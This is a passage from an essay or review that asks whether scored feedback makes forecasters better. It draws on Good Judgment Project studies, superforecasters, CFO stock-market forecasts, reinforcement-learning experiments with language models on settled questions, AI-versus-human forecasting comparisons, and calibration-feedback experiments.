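From the second season on, returning forecasters competed alongside new recruits on the same questions. Chang and colleagues found that a previous season's experience did not significantly improve people's scores, whether or not they had received training. This is the sceptics' best single piece of evidence, because the veterans had already received months of scores. They had also chosen to come back, which should have favoured them if keen people forecast better.

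The comparison between newcomers and veterans has some problems. In the third season, the project took in forecasters from rival teams that had lost their funding, so some newcomers probably already had one or two seasons' practice. The project also moved its top 2% into separate elite teams after each season, which removed the best forecasters from the veteran pool. If scores follow a bell curve, though, this worsens the average of the rest by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, too little to hide much learning.

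The analysis could also have missed a small gain. In the fourth season, it covered 233 forecasters, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25. If half of them were veterans, the veterans would have needed a lead of about 0.07 to stand out clearly from chance. An hour of training made a difference of about that size in the same season. So the result rules out a large benefit from a year of scores, but the scores could still have helped somewhat less than the training did.

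Chang and colleagues also looked at targeted practice, their term for the average number of forecasts a person made on each question. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in the first three seasons, but the link was not significant in the fourth. The link is weak evidence of learning anyway, because someone who returns to a question five times has seen more news than someone who answers once, and each correction improves their score under daily scoring. People who update more often may also be more diligent.

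### Three years of confidence and accuracy

If forecasters learn from their scores, we would most expect their calibration to improve, because they can correct overconfidence without learning more about politics. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over the project's first three seasons. For each forecast, they took the outcome the person thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened.

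On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about two points. An earlier review, mostly of laboratory studies, found overconfidence of nine points. Training cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among people in teams.

Forecasters with one, two and three seasons' experience had almost the same calibration, with no statistically significant differences. Moore and colleagues concluded that forecasters were well calibrated from the start, when they had few or no scores to learn from. They noted that if feedback and experience were essential, calibration should have improved over the years.

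The article's results section reports that calibration improved between the beginning and end of a tournament year, but its discussion section reports no evidence of improvement over the year. Even if calibration did improve within a year, forecasters with more years of tournament experience had not accumulated those gains.

One explanation is that the forecasters had little room to improve their calibration. It was worst on forecasts of 100%, which made up 7.8% of the total and came true only 84% of the time. If they had said 84% on all of these, the average Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale would have improved by about 0.002. People who were already close to calibrated couldn't gain much from a better chart, so we can't infer much from this result about novices and severely overconfident people, for whom the last section's evidence was strongest.

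Supporters of scoring also reply that the forecasters may have been careful from the first day because they knew they would be scored. In an earlier study, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from political experts who were promised anonymity and faced no competition, and the experts were overconfident by about 12 points. Moore and colleagues think that scoring against a clear standard was crucial to their own forecasters' good calibration, as it is for weather forecasters. The comparison with Tetlock's experts is loose, since they answered different questions, often about events years away. If it holds, keeping score improves forecasts by making people accountable, not by teaching them from their past scores.

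### Do scores get better within a season?

Some of the project's leaders are more optimistic about learning. In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) conclude from tournaments that participants learn and become more accurate over time, even when forecasting unique and complex events.

Chang and colleagues measured the accuracy of each group's forecasts on every day of a season, across all the questions open that day. They found that both the trained and the untrained group improved as the season went on, and took this as evidence that practice helps.

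But approaching deadlines could produce the same trend. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) shows that in a later IARPA tournament, accuracy on questions that lasted at least 12 weeks rose steadily as the questions neared resolution. Every open question is new early in a season, but later many have been open for months, so daily accuracy would improve even if forecasters' skill did not.

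A rise in accuracy over time can be misleading. Moore and colleagues reported that forecasters were right 57.0% of the time in the first month of the first season and 76.1% of the time in the last month of the third. They warned against comparing the two figures because the questions had changed. Comparing veterans with newcomers avoids this problem because both groups face the same questions at the same time.

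Another apparent sign of learning comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), a study of how the project's forecasters revised their predictions. The best forecasters made frequent, small changes. People who updated often also improved over time, but this seems to mean that their forecasts on a question got better as they took in more information, not that their skill grew from one season to the next.

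*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports the result that is hardest for sceptics to explain. Intelligence, as measured by a pattern-recognition test, predicted accuracy better early in the tournament than late. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, a statistically significant drop. Practice may have allowed less gifted forecasters to catch up, as the study suggests. The later questions may also have depended less on the kind of reasoning the test measures, and this comparison does not separate the effect of practice at forecasting from the effect of seeing scores.

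### How stable forecasting skill is

The same study tested whether accuracy is a matter of luck. If it were, people who did well on some questions would be no more likely than others to do well on the rest. The 743 forecasters who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions were far more consistent than that, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. This means, roughly, that if they had answered a second, equally long set of questions, their average scores on the two sets would have had a correlation of 0.88.

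A long record is much more reliable than a short one. The average forecaster in the study attempted 121 questions. If the reliability of a record of that length is 0.88, the standard formula for shortening a test gives about 0.75 for 50 questions and 0.5 for 15. A manager with 15 settled questions per analyst would have a useful but rough guide to who forecasts well.

Even a rough early ranking of forecasters can hold up over time. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted an average of 15. They then followed both groups through the other 174 questions. The gap between the groups averaged 0.54 standard deviations and lasted for the two years.

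Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, linked forecasters' results across all four of the project's seasons. Accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 for the three pairs of seasons, an average of 0.70. Past accuracy was the best predictor they tested, better than how often people updated or how well they explained their reasoning.

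This number overstates the stability of skill in the narrow sense of accuracy, because Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered. If two people are both 0.3 better than average, but one answers 90% of the questions and the other 20%, their adjusted scores are 0.27 and 0.06. If both keep the same habits next season, their adjusted scores will show the same gap, although neither is the better judge. An organisation that wants useful forecasters may not mind, since it benefits from diligence as well as judgement.

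Forecasters who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone, and most returning team members stayed in teams. Some of what looks like lasting personal skill must therefore be continued help from good teammates.

Himmelstein and colleagues found that skill was also stable in IARPA's later tournament, which began in 2017 and randomly assigned forecasters to the competing research groups. Intelligence tests and similar measures helped predict accuracy at the start, when nobody had a track record, but past accuracy predicted it better as questions closed.

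These studies compare forecasters only with each other, so they don't show that forecasters failed to improve. Stable relative performance shows that a track record is a good measure of skill. To argue that scores don't make forecasters better, sceptics have to rely on evidence about veteran forecasters and on the calibration results.

### Better group forecasts from the same people

An organisation can improve its forecasts by using people's past records to decide whom to listen to. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts made on each question and compared their average with the average of only the ten or twenty from people who had done best in the previous season. Selecting people this way was among the most effective methods of improving the combined forecast. Picking single forecasts worked less well. The correlation between someone's past accuracy and the quality of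 any one forecast was only 0.13, since even an excellent forecast can score badly when an unlikely event happens.

An organisation can also keep all its forecasters and give more weight to those with better records. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier work in which this weighting helped the project's polls of forecasters beat prediction markets, where people trade bets whose prices serve as probabilities. They also cite a 2005 study that found no benefit from it.

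The project's best formula gave forecasters different weights, counted recent forecasts more than old ones, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The last step makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of information. If several each have a separate reason to say 70%, the reasons together justify more than 70%. Squaring the odds is one simple way to allow for this. It turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, which raises the probability to about 84%.

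Tetlock and colleagues estimated how much each part of the project contributed to its success. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of its advantage over rival teams. Trained forecasters did about 10% better than untrained ones, and people in teams or markets did about 10% better than those who worked alone. The largest gain, a further 35% over a simple average, came from statistical methods applied after the forecasters had finished, so it didn't require any of them to improve. These figures are rough and have different baselines, so they shouldn't be added together.

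### Superforecasters and regression to the mean

The project's most famous use of scores was to choose its superforecasters. After the first season, it put the five best performers from each of the twelve groups into five elite teams of twelve. It repeated the selection each year, taking the top 2%.

Before seeing the results, the researchers informally asked experts what would happen. Some expected no effect, because the winners had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average. Others thought the title would make them overconfident. The optimists pointed out that past performance and intelligence are the best predictors of future performance, and thought able people would stimulate each other.

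We can use the correlation of 0.70 to estimate roughly how far they should have fallen. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. In the next season, we would expect them to be about 70% as far ahead, or 1.7 standard deviations. They would still be excellent forecasters, but they would have lost about 30% of their lead even if their skill hadn't changed.

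Mellers and colleagues found no evidence that the superforecasters regressed to the mean in the second season, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports the same for two years in a row. On second-season questions open for at least a month, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, on the 0-to-2 scale. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and 0.26. The superforecasters were better calibrated than regular forecasters who had both training and a team, the best-supported group, but much of their advantage over everyone else came from better discrimination.

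AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and describes this as some regression to the mean. A group's average can hold steady while some members drop out of the top rank, provided the others do well enough. A 70% retention rate is also high. If accuracy were pure luck, only about 2% of forecasters would stay in the top 2%, and with a correlation of 0.70 between seasons, about 30% would.

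The superforecasters did better in their second season than we would expect from their first-season scores alone. This counts against the view that scores only identify talent, because something seems to have improved their performance enough to cancel the expected fall. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* offers four explanations that reinforce each other: mental ability and style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a stimulating environment. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

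Each superforecaster got a flattering title and, at the same time, eleven talented teammates who shared news and argued about the evidence. They also worked much harder than members of regular teams. In the second season they answered 95 questions on average, against 61, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to use later tournaments to find out how well the superforecasters would have done without the title, and how ordinary forecasters would do if told they were "late bloomers".

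Scores may also have helped the top forecasters by making them want to defend a high rank or by showing them which habits worked. The project invited all of its top scorers into elite teams, so it had no equally good forecasters who got the scores without the title and the teammates. It could have tested the effect of the scores by leaving half of the top scorers in their old groups.

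## The case that slow, scarce and noisy outcomes teach little

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters waited about three months, on average, to learn how a question had turned out, while a weather forecaster waits a day. A finance chief who predicts next year's stock market return waits a year for one result, and much of that result is chance. On the third view of scoring, these differences largely determine whether forecasters learn from their scores. By this account, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved at once because they got a report on 200 answers from a single sitting. The tournament's veterans did no better than newcomers because even a season of scores on world events gives a person little to learn from.

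### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where the results people see are prompt, accurate and typical of the situations they will face later, from "wicked" ones, where results are missing, late or misleading. His best-known example is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before his patients had symptoms. He examined their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Because his predictions kept coming true, a Brier score would have made him look like a skilled diagnostician.

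A forecast can also prompt action that prevents the event it predicted. Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance of a border attack, the government sends troops, and the attacker backs down. The analyst's Brier score is 0.49, while a colleague who said 10% gets 0.01. An analyst who learns from scores like these will learn to give fewer warnings.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick decisions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust a skilled intuition only if two conditions hold. The environment must contain regular links between the signs people can see and what happens next, and people must have had long practice, with good feedback, to learn those links. People can still learn when chance affects the outcomes, as in poker, where the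 odds are stable and a serious player sees thousands of hands. Kahneman and Klein thought that people who predict individual stock prices or long-term political events have no such regularities to learn.

This argument is about intuition and doesn't quite settle whether scored feedback helps. A forecaster who can't tell which stocks will rise could still learn to state less confidence. Anyone arguing against scoring also has to explain why people fail to learn that much simpler lesson.

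### How experts explain their misses

Forecasters can excuse a miss instead of learning from it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes going back to many of the overconfident political experts he had studied, once the outcomes were known, and asking what they now thought. Some of those whose predictions had failed said that a shock from outside politics had spoiled a sound forecast, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen and they were only wrong about the timing. Others said that politics is too unpredictable for one result to mean anything, or that they had made the right mistake because erring in the other direction would have been more dangerous.

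Tetlock had also asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. These answers imply how far the experts should change their minds once the outcome is known. An expert who is 80% sure of a theory might give an event a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival is. If the event happens, the expert should be only 57% sure of the theory. When the outcome favored the rival view, experts usually changed their minds much less than their own answers implied, and those who explained most things by one big idea changed theirs least. Many also remembered their original forecasts as closer to the truth than they had been.

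A written probability and a fixed scoring rule remove several of these excuses. A recorded forecast can't be misremembered, and a deadline keeps forecasters from claiming they were right but early. But someone who gave 80% to an event that didn't happen can still say, sometimes correctly, that this was the one time in five when an 80% forecast should fail. Only a longer record can show whether their 80% forecasts fail about that often.

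### How long a record has to be

Suppose a forecaster's 80% predictions come true 65% of the time. If 80% were accurate, the share that came true in a record of *n* predictions would typically differ from 80% by 40 ÷ √*n* percentage points, the standard error. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and the expected gap of 15 points reaches that size after 29 predictions.

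Even then, the forecaster has only about an even chance of noticing. The expected gap sits right on the threshold, and luck is as likely to shrink the actual gap as to widen it. For an 80% chance of detecting the error, the record needs about 60 forecasts:

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.477) ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 62

The 1.96 is the usual threshold of about two standard errors, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it, and 0.477 replaces 0.4 because results vary slightly more when the true rate is 65%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller errors and shows how many years someone making ten 80% forecasts a year would need.

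| Says | Right | Forecasts until the expected gap is two standard errors | Forecasts for an 80% chance of detection | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 29 | about 60 | 6 |
| 80% | 70% | 64 | about 140 | 14 |
| 80% | 75% | 256 | about 530 | 53 |

These figures are optimistic. Few people make all their forecasts at one confidence level, though they can pool the levels to look for general overconfidence. Questions whose outcomes share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. And a forecaster who corrects the error after six years needs several more years to check that the correction worked.

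Learning which signs predict an event is slower still. Suppose governments with some warning sign fall 60% of the time and those without it 40% of the time. That difference would be very useful to know, but a forecaster would need about 94 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take about 19 years at ten cases a year.

But a forecaster can adjust before the results reach statistical significance. Suppose they trust their 80% as much as they would trust a record of 24 correct out of 30. If they then get six of the next ten right, the combined record is 30 out of 40, and they should start saying 75%. However, a forecaster whose 80% is accurate will get six or fewer right out of ten about one time in eight, and will then lower it by mistake. So forecasters can learn something from a short record, but slowly and with mistakes along the way.

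### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Very large errors, however, can show up after only a few forecasts. If someone's 80% ranges contain the true value only 31.5% of the time, the expected gap between the two rates exceeds two standard errors after three forecasts. Anyone with that record who forecasts for years has enough evidence to notice.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, studied forecasters with that record, using a quarterly survey that asks chief financial officers to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each officer gives a best guess, a low figure that the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The return should therefore fall between the low and high figures 80% of the time. The researchers could trace 14,800 forecasts made over 12 years to more than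 2,800 people.

On average, the officers expected a return of 5.0%, which matched the average actual return. But their ranges were far too narrow, at 14.3 percentage points on average. Between 1950 and 2018, a range had to run from −12.5% to 28.1%, or 40.6 points, to contain 80% of yearly returns, and only 3.5% of the officers' ranges were that wide. Across all the surveys, the ranges contained the outcome 31.5% of the time. The rate was 36.8% up to the middle of 2011 and 24.0% afterwards, so the officers got worse as a group. In the survey from the start of 2008, none of the 280 officers gave a range that contained the next year's return.

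Boutros and colleagues looked for learning in 4,643 pairs of forecasts that the same officer had made a year apart. About 70% of the first forecasts missed. After a miss, the officer's next range was about 2.0 points wider, up from an average of 12.3. After a hit, it was 5.6 points narrower. Both figures are adjusted for differences between officers and between survey dates. Ranges that miss tend to be unusually narrow, so regression to the mean would produce some of this by itself, but Boutros and colleagues still found learning when they controlled for it.

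The officers also seem to have remembered their earlier forecasts. When the market finished above their range, they mostly raised the upper part, and when it finished below, they mostly extended the lower part downward. So outcomes changed their forecasts in a sensible direction, but by too little. If each miss widened the range by two points, an officer with a 12-point range would need 14 misses in a row to reach 40 points.

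The response also faded, from a widening of 3.0 points after an officer's first miss to none by the ninth. Officers whose first four ranges averaged less than 10 points most needed to learn, but they widened their next range by only 0.3 points after a later miss, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those whose first four averaged more than 20 points widened theirs by 7.4. Among officers who missed, those who then widened their range were right 29% of the time on the next forecast, compared with 19% for those who didn't.

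The officer who answered the quarterly survey most often did so 44 times, which takes 11 years. The officer's first range was 5 points wide. The running average width rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 at the end.

Boutros and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which officers learn by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, but start with strong opinions. An officer has a belief about how much the market varies, and the belief has a strength, which we can express as the number of past years it is worth. If that number is *n*, the rule is:

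new variance = (*n* × old variance + squared surprise) ÷ (*n* + 1)

A range should be 2.65 standard deviations wide. Suppose two officers both expect a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so each gives a range of 14.6 points. The market then falls by 15%, a surprise of 20 points. If the first officer's belief carries as much weight as ten years of data, the next range widens to 21.2 points. If the second officer's belief carries as much weight as a hundred years, it widens only to 15.4 points. In a run of typical years, the first officer would reach a 30-point range after about six years, and the second after about sixty.

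Each further year adds to *n*, so each surprise has less effect than the one before, which matches the fading response. The model also gives a reason why strong opinions go with narrow ranges. Someone who thinks the market varies little will think a few years are enough to show how much it varies.

The model doesn't easily explain the officers who learned least, though. For a given *n*, the formula widens a narrow range by more than a wide one, because the same market return is a bigger surprise to someone with a narrow range. In the survey, officers with narrow ranges widened them by less. The model fits that result only if the officers with the narrowest ranges also held much stronger opinions, which the survey didn't measure. Boutros and colleagues don't claim that officers literally do this calculation. They also take the narrow first ranges as given, although anyone could have looked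 up how much the market had varied since 1950.

*Managerial Recalibration* (Boutros, Graham and Harvey, 2018), an earlier draft by three of the same researchers, used 13,757 forecasts and interpreted the same widening as a sign that finance chiefs learn. Both interpretations are fair, because finance chiefs do learn, but so slowly that most would retire overconfident. The 2020 paper is still a working paper, and its page at the National Bureau of Economic Research lists no journal version.

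The survey is better evidence about the effect of seeing outcomes than about the effect of receiving scores. The officers could see the market's return, but Boutros and colleagues don't mention the survey sending them any score or summary of their past ranges. An officer had to keep their own count to learn that, say, seven of their last nine ranges had missed. Supporters of scoring can say that this feedback was exactly what the officers lacked. But a few years of results were enough to reveal the error, so the scarcity of outcomes alone can't explain why it lasted.

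### Training language models on settled questions

Researchers can use language models to test what happens when outcomes aren't scarce. A model's training text stops at some date, so the model can forecast later events without knowing the outcomes, and researchers who know them can score the forecasts at once. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The model gets thousands of results in a few days and cannot explain any of them away.

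Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small model on 10,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and on another 100,000 questions written by a program. They used the Brier score as the reward. A person who made ten forecasts a year would need a thousand years to answer the Polymarket questions alone. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model that was then among the strongest. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the events happened, fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Some of the gain came from combining seven answers to each question rather than from learning. The betting market's prices scored 0.151, much better than any of the models.

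Smaller sets of questions can also work. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on only 1,028 settled events. The model searched the news and forecast each event at several dates before it settled, with a score for each date. On new events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 0-to-2 scale, where spreading the probability evenly over the options scored 0.771. Its favourite outcome happened in 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. When trained on one date per event, the model reached a Brier score of only 0.668. The additional dates brought no additional outcomes, so the model had been held back partly by how little training it got from each outcome.

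Ye and colleagues then separated two sources of the gain by giving other models the articles that one version of the model had found. Better articles accounted for an improvement of 0.011 to 0.016, and turning the same articles into better probabilities accounted for about 0.06.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, got a less impressive result with 2,113 settled questions. Their trained model scored 0.254 on 265 new questions, where lower is better. That was narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but worse than the 0.250 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any on which the market was nearly certain, and the models weren't given the market's price. The gains were clearer in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions the model answered, which rose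 from 79% to nearly 100%. Afifi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jeen and colleagues, who trained a larger model on about 10,000 questions. It gained seven points on the forecasting site Metaculus's scale with research notes and three points without them.

Models can learn the wrong lesson from an exact score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model answers 80% on one try and 100% on another. If the event happens, the 100% answer has the better Brier score by 0.04, and if it doesn't, the 100% answer is worse by 0.36. Over five such questions, the 100% answer typically scores slightly better four times and much worse once, so the 80% answer has the better average. But the usual training method rescales each comparison to the same size, so each small gain counts as much as the large loss, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

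Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. Their model trained with the usual method put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, including many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without the rescaling. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of the same drift and suggests stopping training early as one remedy. People could make the same mistake if they remember how often they were right but forget how badly wrong they were otherwise.

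A large number of questions does not guarantee improvement either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions made from news stories, and it forecast about as well as a model many times its size. But *Curating the Future*, from the same project, reports that training on the raw questions made the model worse, and that it improved only when trained on carefully selected questions. When Ye and colleagues used this training method as a comparison, the model's Brier score on their own test worsened slightly, from 0.731 to 0.765. The model had learned to forecast from articles picked for it, and when it had to search for itself, it searched less than the untrained model did.

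All these results depend on the model not already knowing the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that some settled questions may appear in a model's training text. A search engine can also return an article updated after the event. The choice of questions can reveal the answer too. If researchers collect settled questions in June, they will include one about whether a minister will resign by December only if the minister has already resigned.

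Most of the experiments take serious precautions against leaked answers. Turtel and colleagues tested their model only on questions that came after every training question had settled, kept only those due to close by the time they built the set, and used another model to look for articles that seemed to reveal later events. Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after their model's release and gave it an archive of dated articles. Afifi and colleagues searched the live web through three filters, which leaves more room for a leak. *FutureWorld* (2026) used the cleanest design, which is to train on questions that are still open and wait for the answers. It tested its model on the same 500 questions after each of eight days of training, and the forecasts improved.

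Scarcity is an obstacle, and a model that gets thousands of outcomes does become a better forecaster. The gains are moderate, with Brier scores falling by around 12 to 14% in the two clearest cases, and much of the improvement is in how the model turns evidence into probabilities. Chance still limits how much each outcome can teach. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes getting round this limit by training on the market's price instead of the outcome. A yes-or-no result for a 70% event typically differs from 70 by 46 points. If the market's price is typically off by ten points, one price gives about as much information as 21 outcomes. With only 512 questions, small models trained this way beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People could use the same method by comparing their forecasts with a good market's before anyone knows the answer, but they would mostly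 be learning to agree with the market.

The models' success doesn't carry over directly to people, because reinforcement learning adjusts the model slightly after every batch of answers, while a person has to work out what to change from a score. Kacholia tested something closer to the human case in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, where nine language models reviewed their own forecasting performance and rewrote their instructions in response. Their forecasts didn't improve.

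### AI forecasters against skilled people

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems are about level with very good human forecasters on the kinds of questions that tournaments ask. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far. A score of zero would mean that the teams were equal, and −20 means roughly that the Pros gave a fifth more probability to what happened.

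| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Individual Pros still do well. Four of the ten beat every single bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute published a second comparison in July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, and one ranked above it on questions from prediction markets. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions.

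Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also said that some "market" questions could be answered from sports or climate databases, and that an AI system might score well by copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. These are reasonable criticisms of that benchmark, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. It also cited the Pros' large lead at Metaculus, which had disappeared by the time the 2026 results came out.

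The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, mainly because they can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind those systems.

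Most of this progress seems to have come from stronger general models and better ways of feeding them information, rather than from scored training. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, by the AI forecasting company Mantic, describes the most successful tournament recipe so far as an off-the-shelf model with a system for gathering relevant news. Mantic knows of no forecasting training behind those models. On Ye and colleagues' test, a mid-sized model reached 0.626 after scored training, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 with no such training.

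Stronger models aren't automatically well calibrated, though. On 126 simulated market questions in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5.5 was more than 80% confident about a third of the time, and 79% of those forecasts were right. The market was that confident more often, and 95% of its confident forecasts were right. A smaller model that the researchers trained with scores came much closer to the market, so scored training may still help the best models.

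The systems around the models matter a lot too. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use nearly the same simple instructions, so differences between them mostly reflect the underlying models. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, none made the top ten and only one made the top twenty, because other people's bots had pulled ahead with more research, more models and better ways of combining answers. Metaculus likewise concluded from a survey of 39 developers that these choices matter much more once everyone uses a frontier model.

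The developers get scores after every season and change their bots in response, so they too might learn from scored feedback. Metaculus asked them what others should learn from their experience, but warned that few developers can test one version of a bot against another, so some of the lessons they report are probably wrong.

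## Does feedback add knowledge or only correct stated confidence?

Ye and colleagues trained a model on events whose outcomes were known, and it improved mostly by turning the same news articles into better probabilities. Scores might help people in the same way, by improving their calibration without teaching them more about elections or football.

Supporters of scoring rely mainly on evidence about calibration, while sceptics point out that much of superforecasters' lead came from discrimination. If scoring improves only calibration, both sides are interpreting their own evidence correctly.

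### Fifty-five football games a week

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared four kinds of feedback on one task. In each of four weekly sessions, subjects picked the winners of 55 college football games and gave each pick a probability from 50% to 100%. Before each of the last three sessions, they got feedback on their earlier forecasts. One group got outcome feedback, a list of its predictions beside the actual scores. A second group got feedback on calibration, and a third on discrimination. The fourth got "covariance" feedback, which is based on a different way of dividing the Brier score and includes measures such as the gap between the average probability a person gave to events that happened and the average given to events that didn't.

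In Benson and Önkal's study, calibration feedback improved calibration and made people less prone to forecast too high. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and discrimination and covariance feedback had hardly more. Discrimination didn't improve even among people who got feedback on it. Benson and Önkal concluded that improving it "requires more than comprehension of the resolution concept and related performance feedback". This seems plausible because a low discrimination score doesn't show which teams will win.

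The gain from calibration feedback came in one step, after the second report and before the third session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees needed only one report, but it covered 200 answers. The smaller number of forecasts here may explain the delay. With 55 forecasts, chance typically moves a person's share of correct picks by about six percentage points, so someone who is ten points overconfident could reasonably attribute the gap to bad luck. After 110 forecasts, the typical error is under five points, and a ten-point gap is harder to dismiss.

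People who got performance feedback also moved from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones (0.7 instead of 0.73, say), and those who got calibration or discrimination feedback used fewer different probabilities altogether. Rounding to the nearest tenth worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0008 (0.1² ÷ 12), even if the second digit was informative. But the change suggests that they paid attention to the probability scale rather than to the teams.

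The group that saw only the results became less overconfident over the four weeks, but its Brier score and calibration got worse. The experiment had no group without feedback, as Niu and Harvey point out in their review of this research, so we can't tell whether feedback, practice, or a run of less predictable games caused these changes.

### A chart and a lecture

Stone and Opel did include an untreated group, and they tested knowledge and calibration training on the same task. They randomly assigned 84 students to three groups. Each student judged 100 slides of artworks before training and 100 after it, half hard and half easy. For each slide, students estimated the chance that the work came from the later of two named periods. The first group got a chart of its own calibration and a few minutes' advice. The second heard a half-hour lecture on the four periods, received a handout listing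 five to ten features of each, and practised on 20 slides. The third did an unrelated task.

| | Calibration chart (29 students) | Art history lecture (30) | No feedback (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence in points | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Hard slides: discrimination | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
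| Easy slides: correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence in points | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Easy slides: discrimination | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

On the hard slides, the chart cut overconfidence by about six points more than doing nothing did, an effect of roughly half a standard deviation that only just reached statistical significance. The chart group did this by rarely answering 0% or 100% and mostly staying between 30% and 70%, while the other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answer. This caution helped on the hard slides, where the students had been far too sure, but left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides, where their confidence had already been nearly right.

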